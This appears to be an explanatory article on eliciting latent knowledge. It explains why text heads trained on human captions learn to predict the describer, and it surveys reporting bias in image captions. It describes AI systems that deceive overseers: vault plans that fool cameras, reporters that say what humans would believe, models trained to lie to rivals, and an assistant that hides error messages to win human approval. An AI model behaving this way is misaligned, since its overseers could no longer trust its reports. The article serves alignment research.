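# Why text heads trained on human captions learn to predict the human describer

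## Predictors, text heads and the two things a text head can learn

Many machine-learning systems learn about the world without learning to describe it in words. A model that forecasts the next few seconds of a video has to keep track of where things are and how they move, but it stores this information as thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. A text head is a component that turns such numbers into sentences or answers to questions. Engineers usually train it on text that people wrote about the same scenes, such as captions or medical reports.

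A text head that does well on the training examples may have learned to put the model's internal record into words, or it may have learned to predict what a person looking at the scene would write. Both skills produce the same sentences unless the model has picked up something important that people could not see, which is also when people would most want to use the text head.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, presents the problem using an imaginary vault with a diamond in it.

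### The vault and its predictor

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that keep thieves away from a diamond. The actuators combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a model that engineers train to predict something other than descriptions, in this case video. Given what the camera shows now and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, the predictor outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate those judgments, and a search procedure tries many action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video gets a good score from that model.

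Nothing in this loop checks the diamond itself, so a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal scores as well as one that keeps the real diamond there. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular account of the problem, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they don't want safety to depend on them. A clever enough plan could get past those too, and the owner would have to add sensors forever to keep up with their own security system.

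They propose asking the predictor instead. To forecast what a camera will show after somebody has tampered with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. It does this in its latent state, the internal numbers that encode what is going on, including things no camera shows.

To make this concrete they use a variational autoencoder, a type of model that generates data by way of a compact internal code. Call the two stretches of video *before* and *after*, the vault's plan *action*, and the latent state *z*. The predictor then learns three probability distributions:

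- p(z | before, action): the latent states to expect, given the opening video and the plan.
- p(z | before, action, after): the latent states that fit once the later video is available as well.
- p(after | z): what the camera shows if the world is as z encodes it.

Training lowers a loss with two parts. One part measures how far the model's expectation about z before it sees the outcome is from its conclusion about z afterward. The other is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the video that followed. Neither part has a term for diamonds or language. If z comes to encode where the diamond is, it does so because that helps predict the video.

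The text head takes a question and a latent state z and outputs an answer. Christiano and colleagues call it a "reporter" and draw it as an extra output on the predictor's network, so it shares all the computation used to work out the situation. During training, a person watches a clip, asks a question they feel sure they can answer, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and judges the text head's answer.

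That person is the describer, someone whose captions, reports or answers serve as training labels. The observations are everything the describer can see, here the video and the list of actions, and they never include z.

### Human simulator and direct translator

To show what a text head could learn from this, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the describer reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. They grant that a real neural network would be messier. The describer's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such variable. It might instead have one for each point in space, recording what is there.

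A *direct translator* is a text head that maps the latent state into human terms, regardless of what a describer would have believed. In the example, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, checks which of the describer's options covers those coordinates, and outputs that option.

A *human simulator* is a text head that outputs its prediction of what a describer would say on seeing the observations. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, applies the describer's style of reasoning to them, and does not use the rest of the latent state. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as giving what the human *should* believe and the human simulator as giving what the human *would* believe.

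Here is how each answers the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal room: nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Visible tampering: a robber takes the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the room, and the camera catches the screen going up | A screen moving into place, then the diamond | No | No |
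| Invisible tampering: the same theft, but the screen goes up between two camera frames | The diamond | Yes | No |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the screen in a series of attempts. The screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up too fast for the camera to capture. Almost nothing about the theft changes between the ninth and tenth attempts. The direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes" because the describer no longer has any evidence of the theft.

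Describers can label the normal room and the visible tampering correctly, and on those clips the two text heads can't be told apart. A training set made up of such clips gives both the same loss. (Should a describer ever label an invisible theft as a safe diamond, the loss would favour the human simulator outright.)

When the labels are text, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. A text head that gave the describer's answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that example, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, whether or not the answer was true.

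A regularizer is a penalty that engineers add to the loss to favour one kind of solution among those that fit the labels. Training then minimises the loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ is the penalty's weight. If a direct translator and a human simulator fit the labels equally well, training favours the one with the lower penalty. Much of the hope for direct translation has therefore depended on finding a penalty that is lower for the direct translator.

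*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models, still uses this vocabulary. It distinguishes a direct translator, which reports what a model internally represents, from a human simulator, which reports what a judge would infer from limited evidence.

### When a predictor "knows" something

All of this assumes that the predictor knows the diamond has gone. Christiano and colleagues don't define what it means for a predictor to know something. They say that people still have to judge this for now, and they give informal criteria that, when met together, make a strong case that the predictor knows a fact. The three most important are that the fact affects the observations, that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is part of the reason the predictor's loss is low.

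Suppose the robber's screen sometimes rips an hour later and exposes an empty pedestal, so that the theft affects the video. A predictor with an internal feature that is active whenever a screen hides an empty pedestal will forecast those rips better than one without it. Training therefore favors the feature, because it lowers the loss. It then seems reasonable to say that the predictor knows about the theft. That claim would be much weaker if the feature merely correlated with thefts and had no influence on the forecast.

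The question also has to be clear, as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, and who ask an AI system that tracks viruses about miasma. The researchers don't treat an odd answer as a failure, because the human concept is too poor to determine what a right answer would be.

Philosophers have proposed similar tests from a different starting point. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four conditions under which an internal state of a language model counts as belief-like. The state should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, coherent enough not to represent both a sentence and its negation as true, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Accuracy corresponds closely to tracking a fact, and use to lowering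 the loss.

Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work found that a probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it has learned. A probe is a small model that reads a property off another model's internal numbers. They tested probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes scored above 80% on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France." The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original data. A better way to check whether a model uses an internal representation is to alter the representation and see whether the model's output changes to match.

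Information can be readable in a video model's encoding without its predictor using it. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. It has an encoder, which turns visible video into numbers, and a separate predictor, which fills in the numbers for regions hidden from the encoder. They rendered simple scenes in which a box closes over a ball. From the encoder's numbers for the closed box, a linear probe could tell whether the ball was inside with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 for the full 3.5 seconds after the box closed. Then they had the box open again and used the predictor to fill in the interior. When the box had been closed for only half a second, the encoder's probe found a ball in the predictor's output in 2% of scenes, and after longer delays it found none.

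The ball's presence in the box can be read from V-JEPA 2's encoder output, but the prediction hardly relies on that information. Some of it remains in the predictor's output, since a new probe trained on that output could still separate the ball scenes from control scenes almost perfectly. A text head with access to the encoder's output might well learn to answer "the ball is in the box" even though the predictor predicts an empty box.

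Xie and Alanwar also closed the gap with little training. After 3,000 steps on synthetic container scenes, the predictor's output lay closer to a world with the ball than to one without it in 100% of scenes, up from at most 17%. The training and test scenes came from the same renderer, so this result is only weak evidence about boxes in general. It does suggest that a predictor's knowledge in the stronger sense depends on its training and must be checked case by case.

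### What a sentence can match

Suppose the question is instead "Where is the diamond?" and the robber has already carried it abroad. The predictor never learned how quickly this gang works, so it encodes the diamond as still in the robber's pack. The describer, watching a film of a quiet room, thinks it is on the pedestal. A text head could output "out of the country", which is true, "in the robber's pack", which matches what the predictor encodes, or "on the pedestal", which matches the describer's belief. A direct translator would output "in the robber's pack", which is wrong.

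*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this as definitions. Y is the thing being asked about, here the diamond's location, and y is the answer.

- The answer is *truthful* if Y = y.
- It is *honest* if y is the most probable value of Y according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes.
- It comes from an *evaluation simulator* if y is the evaluator's best guess about Y, given what the evaluator observes. This is the human simulator under a wider name, since whatever checks the answers need not be a person.

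In *latent state*, "latent" refers to a model's internal numbers, while in *latent knowledge* it refers to facts that the person asking cannot observe, whether or not the system can. Neptune was latent in this second sense for every astronomer until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope. Better instruments can let a system know more than a person, but this can also happen when both have the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to its operator. The operator can't make sense of the readings, so the drone may have far better guesses about the shapes around it. Similarly, a describer who sees every frame can still know less than a predictor.

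Truth is too much to demand of a text head, because it can't report what its predictor never learned. It can always be honest, though. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a system with enough capability and information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones.

Short of that point, a text head's score can mislead in both directions. On everyday footage of the vault, the truth, the predictor's belief and the describer's belief all agree, so either a human simulator or a direct translator could get a perfect score. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because a faithful text head will pass on its predictor's mistakes. The informative cases are those in which the describer is wrong and there is independent evidence that the predictor is right.

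Such cases are scarce in training data because developers can compare a sentence only with something they have. They don't have the predictor's belief in readable form, which is why they wanted a text head, and they have the truth only where they can check it. They have plenty of text from describers, but even that text is an imperfect record of what describers believe, since nobody who captions a photograph writes down everything they can see in it.

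## Why training on human descriptions rewards predicting the describer

Cross-entropy loss falls as a text head gets better at predicting the sentences in its training set. If people wrote those sentences, the text head with the lowest loss is the one that best predicts what people write. A short derivation makes this exact and shows which facts about a scene can affect that head's output.

### The text head with the lowest loss

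Suppose a developer draws scenes at random, runs the predictor on each one to get a latent state z, and has a describer write a text t about it. Let p(t | z) be how often describers write t when the latent state is z, and let q(t | z) be the probability the text head gives to t. The loss on one example is −log q(t | z), which splits into two parts:

−log q(t | z) = −log p(t | z) + log [p(t | z) / q(t | z)]

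Now average over all scenes and texts. The average of −log p(t | z) is the conditional entropy H(T | Z). It measures how unpredictable the describer's text remains to someone who knows z exactly, and nothing about the text head can change it. The average of the other logarithm is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. So:

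expected loss = H(T | Z) + expected KL(p(t | z) ‖ q(t | z))

KL divergence is never negative because log x is at most x − 1. Under p, the average of log(q/p) is therefore at most the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q and p agree everywhere, so the loss has a single minimum, at q(t | z) = p(t | z), for every latent state that occurs in training.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives this formula for probes that read grammatical properties off a language model's internal numbers. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure whether image models record which features belong to the same object. The labels in that paper give the true contents of each scene, so a probe that predicts them perfectly is also right about the scene. When the labels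 are a describer's sentences, p(t | z) describes the people who write them, and the formula has no term for what the scene actually contains.

Let O(z) be the observations that go with latent state z. Once these are fixed, the rest of z makes no difference to what the describer writes:

p(t | z) = p(t | O(z))

The best text head therefore answers as a human simulator does. If two latent states produce the same video, it gives the same distribution over answers for both, even if the diamond is in a different place in each.

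This assumes that z determines what the camera shows. If z only makes some videos more likely than others, the best text head averages the describer's responses over the possible videos. A hidden fact then matters only to the extent that it helps predict the video. For instance, if the robber's screen has a 5% chance of ripping on camera, the best text head gives some weight to "No", but only because a describer might see the rip.

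Pimentel and colleagues also use the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about anything else. They conclude that the internal numbers of BERT, a language model, hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Similarly, if the describer in the vault example sees only the video, a text head that receives only the video could in principle reach the same minimum loss as one that receives the whole latent state, though access to the latent state may speed up learning.

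This argument assumes that the text head can represent any function of z and that training finds the best one. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) explains that when the family of models is restricted, minimizing cross-entropy selects the best member of that family, which may not be close to p(t | z). A text head might therefore be too small to copy the describer's reasoning, or too small to translate. Experiments with strong models and weak supervisors are relevant to the first possibility.

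### When describers make mistakes

Suppose describers answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 scenes, and 20 of the scenes fool them. A direct translator that has the correct answer for those 20 might give the describer's wrong answer a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6 nats on each. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) A human simulator gives the describer's answer a probability of 99% in every scene.

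| Text head | Total loss on 980 ordinary scenes | Total loss on 20 misleading scenes | Average per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator, 99% on the describer's answer | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| Direct translator, 99% on the true answer | 9.8 | 92.1 | 0.102 |
| Direct translator, 98% on the true answer | 19.8 | 78.2 | 0.098 |

The last row shows the best a direct translator can do by being equally cautious about every scene. This caution hardly helps, because it makes the translator do slightly worse on each ordinary scene.

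The human simulator's advantage over the more confident direct translator is about 92 nats, or 133 bits, over the whole dataset. A training method that prefers simple solutions could in theory still choose the direct translator if it took at least 133 fewer bits to specify. But the gap grows with the data, and at the same error rate it would be about 133,000 bits for a million scenes. Christiano has argued more generally that even a small advantage in fitting the labels eventually wins if the dataset keeps growing.

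Only mistakes that the text head can predict have this effect. If describers sometimes hit the wrong key, and nothing in z predicts when, the typos raise H(T | Z) and increase every text head's loss by the same amount. However, whether a mistake is predictable depends on the predictor.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an earlier statement of the problem by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example in which one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI system's webcam, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. One day the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button, labeling a scarf as a strawberry. A system that represents the control room can use the peel to predict that press, which no concept of "strawberry" could explain.

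In Yudkowsky's argument, a chain of causes runs from the strawberry, through what the person sees and thinks, to the button. A concept near the end of the chain reflects everything before it, including the strawberry, while a concept near the start leaves out whatever happens later. So a system that understands the whole chain will always predict the labels best by modelling the person who makes them. A weak system would treat that person's mistakes as noise, so the problem could go unnoticed until systems are capable enough to model their labellers.

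Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error favors the human simulator, but they think it's a more tractable problem than the tie that error-free labels produce. If some training method preferred the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still prefer it with a small enough number of errors. They suggest several ways to stay within that margin:

- Use a text head that learns from little data. If 10,000 examples are enough, it can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.
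- Train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the label if the describer is no longer confident.
- Find the few labels that most affect the text head's answers in cases where a human simulator and a direct translator would disagree. Then check those labels again or discard them.

The advice about learning from little data has a drawback, because an easy way to speed up learning is to let the text head share more of the predictor's machinery, which may also give the head a ready-made model of how people think.

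Christiano has also argued that labels need only be free of mistakes the model could identify. Suppose a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one that stands behind another. If the predictor doesn't detect that chair either, the wrong label gives the human simulator no advantage over a direct translator, which would give the same answer. The dangerous labels are those where the predictor detects the chair and can also work out why a person would miss it. In such cases a developer might hope to use the model to explain the error, but this requires a model whose explanations people can trust, which is close to what the training is meant to produce.

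### When the labels contain no mistakes

If every label is true and the wording leaves no choice, the two text heads tie, as they did on the vault clips that describers could label correctly. The loss can still have a single minimum, because the formula fixes only what the best text head outputs for each latent state in training, and many different computations could produce that output. A latent state that never occurs in training adds nothing to the expected loss, so the formula does not determine the output for inputs that produce new states.

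Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, deliberately set up such a tie. A language model's prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Under the rules, the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted linear probes on the ally trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer match, and scored them on the rival trials, where the two differ. The score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case with a 1 above a random case with a 0, so guessing gives 0.5.

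In a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, these probes averaged 0.006. They got the rival trials almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. Jayabahu also trained two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with different step sizes and batch sizes. One learned to deceive rivals and its probe scored 0.056, while the other learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit and its probe scored 0.815. In another test, two probes that were both perfect on new ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

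Jayabahu could break the tie by fitting probes on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. Those probes scored 1.000 in every main comparison, though they also had about twice as many examples. The game is only a parallel to the vault, because a prescribed answer differs from a describer's belief. But the remedy shows that a developer would need correct labels for cases in which the two candidates disagree, which for a text head are the cases that fool the describer.

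Without such labels, the result depends on which outcome is easier for the network to learn. Earlier in 2021, before the vault example, Christiano described the two outcomes more generally. He imagined training an AI system to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. Under the *intended policy*, the system answers as well as its knowledge allows. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it says so when asked. Under the *instrumental policy*, it works out which answers will get a low loss and gives those.

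The instrumental policy predicts whatever the loss measures, so when the loss rewards imitation, it is a human simulator. The instrumental policy is a broader worry than the human simulator because changing the loss may only change what the system predicts.

Christiano thought the instrumental policy might be easier to learn mainly because much of it may already exist in the predictor. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them needs a model of what people do, including what they say and write. The text head would only have to point to that part of the model. A direct translator needs rules that connect the predictor's own concepts to words. In Christiano's example, which uses invented figures, the two policies share a world model of a trillion bits. Specifying the instrumental policy takes another 1,000 bits, and specifying the intended one takes another 10,000.

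He also sketched a way to close the gap by learning both policies at once. A correct translation limits how the people in the world model can use language, so it could shorten the model of people by about as many bits as the translation takes to specify. He said that at best this could leave neither policy favored. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to work with Christiano on the idea, identifies many problems with it and patches for some of them.

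Christiano and colleagues later put less weight on the text head reusing the predictor's existing model of people. They argue that the head could learn to model people by itself, and that this could still be simpler than translating from an unfamiliar predictor. If so, blocking access to the predictor's model of people would not solve the problem.

### Whether translation is the natural thing to learn

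After years of conversations about alignment, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists in machine learning think there will be some way to get capable enough models to generalize as intended.

By the time someone asks about the diamond, the predictor has already computed where it is. A direct translator only has to put that location into words, whereas a human simulator has to infer it again from the predicted video, which is poorer evidence, and reach an answer that the predictor's own state contradicts. If networks tend to learn the shorter computation, they should learn to translate.

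Probes on language models provide some evidence for this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) looked for a "truth direction", a single direction in a model's internal numbers that separates true statements from false ones. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them and on question answering. Consistent directions appeared only in the more capable models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including logical, empirical and fictional, transferred well to the other four.

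However, most of these tests don't separate truth from what people believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, since language models learn largely by imitating human text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related objection to the labels. People can look at a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but that label doesn't show how the model classifies the sentence.

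Ying and colleagues did try to separate truth from expectation with two datasets, and their probes did much worse on them. In one, a user claims expertise and states a preferred answer, and the model switches from its own answer to the user's. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a listener would expect false statements. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets, barely better than guessing.

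A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the information was present and the narrower training had failed to pick it out. This is some support for the optimists, but the fix again required correct labels from cases where truth and expectation differ. The researchers had those labels because they knew the answers, but nobody has them for questions that only the predictor can answer.

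Further training may also make the problem worse. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the flattering answers before the developers turned the model into a chat assistant and 0.62 afterward.

The strength of the intuitive argument depends on how hard translation is. If the predictor has something like a single number for "diamond present", translation is easy and training probably produces it. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about predictors whose concepts are so unlike ours that the translation rules take more to specify than the predictor itself. Nobody has shown that real predictors are like this. Christiano says his disagreement with people who think the whole project is hopeless is mainly about method. He wants to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard.

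*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to use generalization deliberately. During training, the model learns to produce answers for evaluators of varying quality, with the quality given as part of the input. A developer can then ask for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. The proposal draws on earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve with scale. It still depends on how the model extrapolates, because none of the training labels came from an ideal evaluator. A model that has understood the pattern can therefore have the same training loss as one that has learned to predict a slightly better-informed human.

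### When several captions are true

Captions can vary in style much more than short answers such as "Yes" and "No", so a text head trained on captions has to model the describer even if the describer is always right.

Suppose a photo shows six cats. Nine in ten people write "a group of cats" and one in ten writes "six cats". The best text head gives these captions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for a loss of 0.33, which is the entropy of the describers' choice. Now take a text head that has the probabilities the other way round because "six cats" is more informative. Its expected loss is:

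−0.9 × log 0.1 − 0.1 × log 0.9 ≈ 2.08

Both captions are true, and the less common one says more about the photo, but the text head that gives it the higher probability has a loss 1.75 nats above the minimum. A text head that always wrote "six cats" would have an infinite loss. In the example with mistaken labels, the direct translator's average disadvantage was 0.09 nats per scene, about a twentieth of the 1.75 nats here.

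A reader commented to Christiano that many strings of words can answer a question correctly, and that the AI system has to pick the one a human would use, which takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. Christiano agreed that developers would have to do something clever to make the intended policy even plausibly optimal.

The pressure from wording is weaker in one respect than the pressure from mistakes, because matching how people speak doesn't require a model of what they falsely believe. A text head could translate the scene first and then apply a rule of style, such as "people rarely count past four". This combination can reach the minimum loss as long as the describer is never wrong, and it would still report a missing diamond. The risk is that a network that has to model how people speak may then easily learn to model their false beliefs too.

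Someone who inspects the best text head's probabilities can also recover a fact that the describer sees but usually leaves out. For example, the head gives "six cats" a probability of 0.1 and "five cats" almost none, which reveals the count. If the describer can't see a fact, the probabilities are the same whether or not it is true. People ordinarily read only the caption, though, and nine times out of ten it will leave out the number.

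### Penalizing only clearly worse answers

Christiano responded to both the wording problem and the data errors by no longer asking for imitation. In the version he published with colleagues, the text head gives an answer A, the training process generates an alternative A′, and a person compares them. A gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′ and 0 otherwise.

For the photo of the cats, "six cats" does not count as worse than "a group of cats", so neither caption gets a penalty and the 1.75 nats disappear. The text head is penalized for a true answer only if the person is confident enough in a mistaken belief to mark that answer wrong.

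The rule is hard to apply to probabilities. Suppose the text head gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room, and it stays. It is hard to call that answer unambiguously worse than 90%, since unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues don't think the difficulty is fundamental. In the variational autoencoder setup, the predictor samples a definite latent state and the text head answers questions about it. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the probability.

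A larger limitation is that the rule doesn't penalize the human simulator either. The direct translator would otherwise score worse than the human simulator, but under the rule they score the same, so which one the network learns still depends on which is easier to learn.

The rule also leaves the cases in which the person is confident but wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied these cases in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. In one example, an assistant installs graphics software by typing commands. Both of its attempts run into an error, but in one the assistant redirects the error message so that it never appears on the screen. The person prefers that attempt because they see no error.

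Lang and colleagues prove that when people see only part of what happened, this method can favor whatever looks best given what those people believe. If the resulting behavior falls short of the best possible, it must inflate people's impression of the outcome more than the best behavior would, spend more effort on making a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what people see. The paper also shows that if the training process correctly models what people can't see, it may sometimes recover what they want from the same comparisons, but in other realistic cases the comparisons leave this ambiguous.

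People in this analysis always state a preference, whereas Christiano's rule lets them abstain. Abstaining would help people who suspect that a quiet screen could hide an error, but not someone who has never heard of redirecting messages and sees one attempt with an error and one without. An AI critic could tell that person that messages can be redirected, which is why Christiano and colleagues combine abstaining with AI critics.

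Ordinary caption training uses whatever sentence a person wrote as the target, including that person's choices about what was worth mentioning. It involves no critics or comparisons.

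## Photo captions: what people leave out and what models trained on them leave out

People who caption a photo mention only about a third of the objects in it. Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, made this rough estimate from 500 Flickr photos in which crowd workers had tried to label everything. On average, each photo contained 8.04 main objects and each caption mentioned 2.7. The gap is an example of reporting bias, the systematic difference between what is in a scene and what people mention.

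The omissions follow patterns. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared captions with object labels in COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photos with five captions each. The most neglected kind of object appeared in captions about half as often as in the photos. For many kinds of object, most of the omitted ones were small or medium-sized. People also leave out what a reader would assume, so they rarely call a banana yellow, though they may call a scooter yellow.

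Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a text head predicts what people write, so training on human photo captions favors learning what people leave out as well as the words they use.

### What people find worth saying

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied four kinds of information that captions tend to lack: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after the photo. Their explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs but no more. Someone who follows these rules has good reasons to omit all four:

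- "A cat left of a dog" may be accurate, but most people would write "a cat and a dog". The longer version makes the cat's position seem important, and it's unclear whose left it means.
- Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers care about the number.
- Nobody writes that a photo of a dog and a cat contains no parrots, unless a reader might expect one.
- If a boy is throwing a ball, readers already know that it will come down.

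A caption writer usually doesn't know what question the caption is meant to answer. Someone who knew that the cat in a photo had just been adopted would have a reason to describe it in more detail.

To measure the omissions, Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of training text for keywords, such as "left of" for spatial relations and "before" for time. They then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because many matches are irrelevant ("jeans under $25" has nothing to do with position). This gave the following estimates of how much of the text really contains each kind of information:

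| Training text | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, image descriptions collected from websites | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO captions | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data of Molmo, another such model | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

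For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. The spatial figure covers only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". It leaves out "next to", which captioners seem to prefer to "left of", so the share of captions with any spatial language is probably higher. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, so a model has some examples to learn from.

### How models do on the omitted information

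Kamath and colleagues then tested models on the same four skills. The spatial test has 412 photos of two household objects, and the model has to choose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". The counting test has 507 photos with two to ten objects. The negation test pairs each of 800 images with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of which is true. The time test has 200 photos, and the model has to decide whether each shows the moment before or after an event.

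The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. OpenCLIP models are contrastive, which means they score how well a caption fits an image but don't write text.

| | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger model | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
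| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The open models scored 54 points below people on average. The commercial models in the study date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones perform.

OpenCLIP does worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four captions deny something that is plainly true of the object, such as "not red" for a red car. A model that ignores the "not" gives these captions high match scores and picks one of them.

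The training method probably contributes to what these models leave out. A contrastive model learns to pick the right caption for an image from a batch, and recognizing the main objects is usually enough to do that. It can ignore "not" or "left of" even when a caption contains them.

Missing text plausibly leads to missing skills, but the amount of relevant text doesn't reliably predict how well a model does. OpenCLIP does best on counting, which is also the most common of the four skills in LAION, although the photos in the counting test originally came from LAION too. LLaVA-1.5's training text has about twice as much spatial language as Molmo's, but Molmo did much better on the spatial test. This may be because Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects, which a keyword search would miss.

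Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captioned images. More computing power did not improve performance on spatial relations or time, and the error rate on negation stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power if the trend continued. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered three of the scores and raised the negation score only from 11.5% to 15.5%. People who write in other languages therefore seem to leave out much the same things.

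These results are for contrastive models trained on captions from the web. Increasing LLaVA-1.5 from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its spatial score from 37.6% to 61.7% but hardly improved the other three scores. Qwen2-VL, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a different mix of data, scored 98.3% on the spatial test.

### Asking people for more

If people leave information out of captions because nobody asked for it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues gave crowd workers the same 100 COCO photos with one of four sets of instructions. Between COCO's original instructions and the set that asked for all four of the following, the number of captions with spatial language rose from 8 to 14, with a count from 23 to 39, with a negation from 2 to 52, and with a reference to time from 2 to 44.

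People added little beyond what they were asked for. Molmo's developers asked for counts and positions, and they got 43 captions with counts and 21 with spatial language, but only one that referred to time. In a separate set of 50 longer captions, each at least 50 words, the share with counts and spatial language roughly doubled, but none contained a negation or a reference to time.

A small experiment suggests that models count better when more of their training data involves counting. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data, 6.9% of which involved counting, gave a score of 50.7%. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't directly test captions written under the new instructions.

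For a text head, new instructions amount to a new describer, one who reports more of what they see.

### What models add

People also add details to captions that they don't strictly need, and they do so unevenly. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* that COCO annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared white. Most of the captioning models the researchers trained on COCO never used racial terms. One newer model used racial or cultural descriptors for 14 images, 10 of which had no such descriptors in their human captions. For example, it described one street scene as having a Mexican restaurant when nothing in the human captions suggested one.

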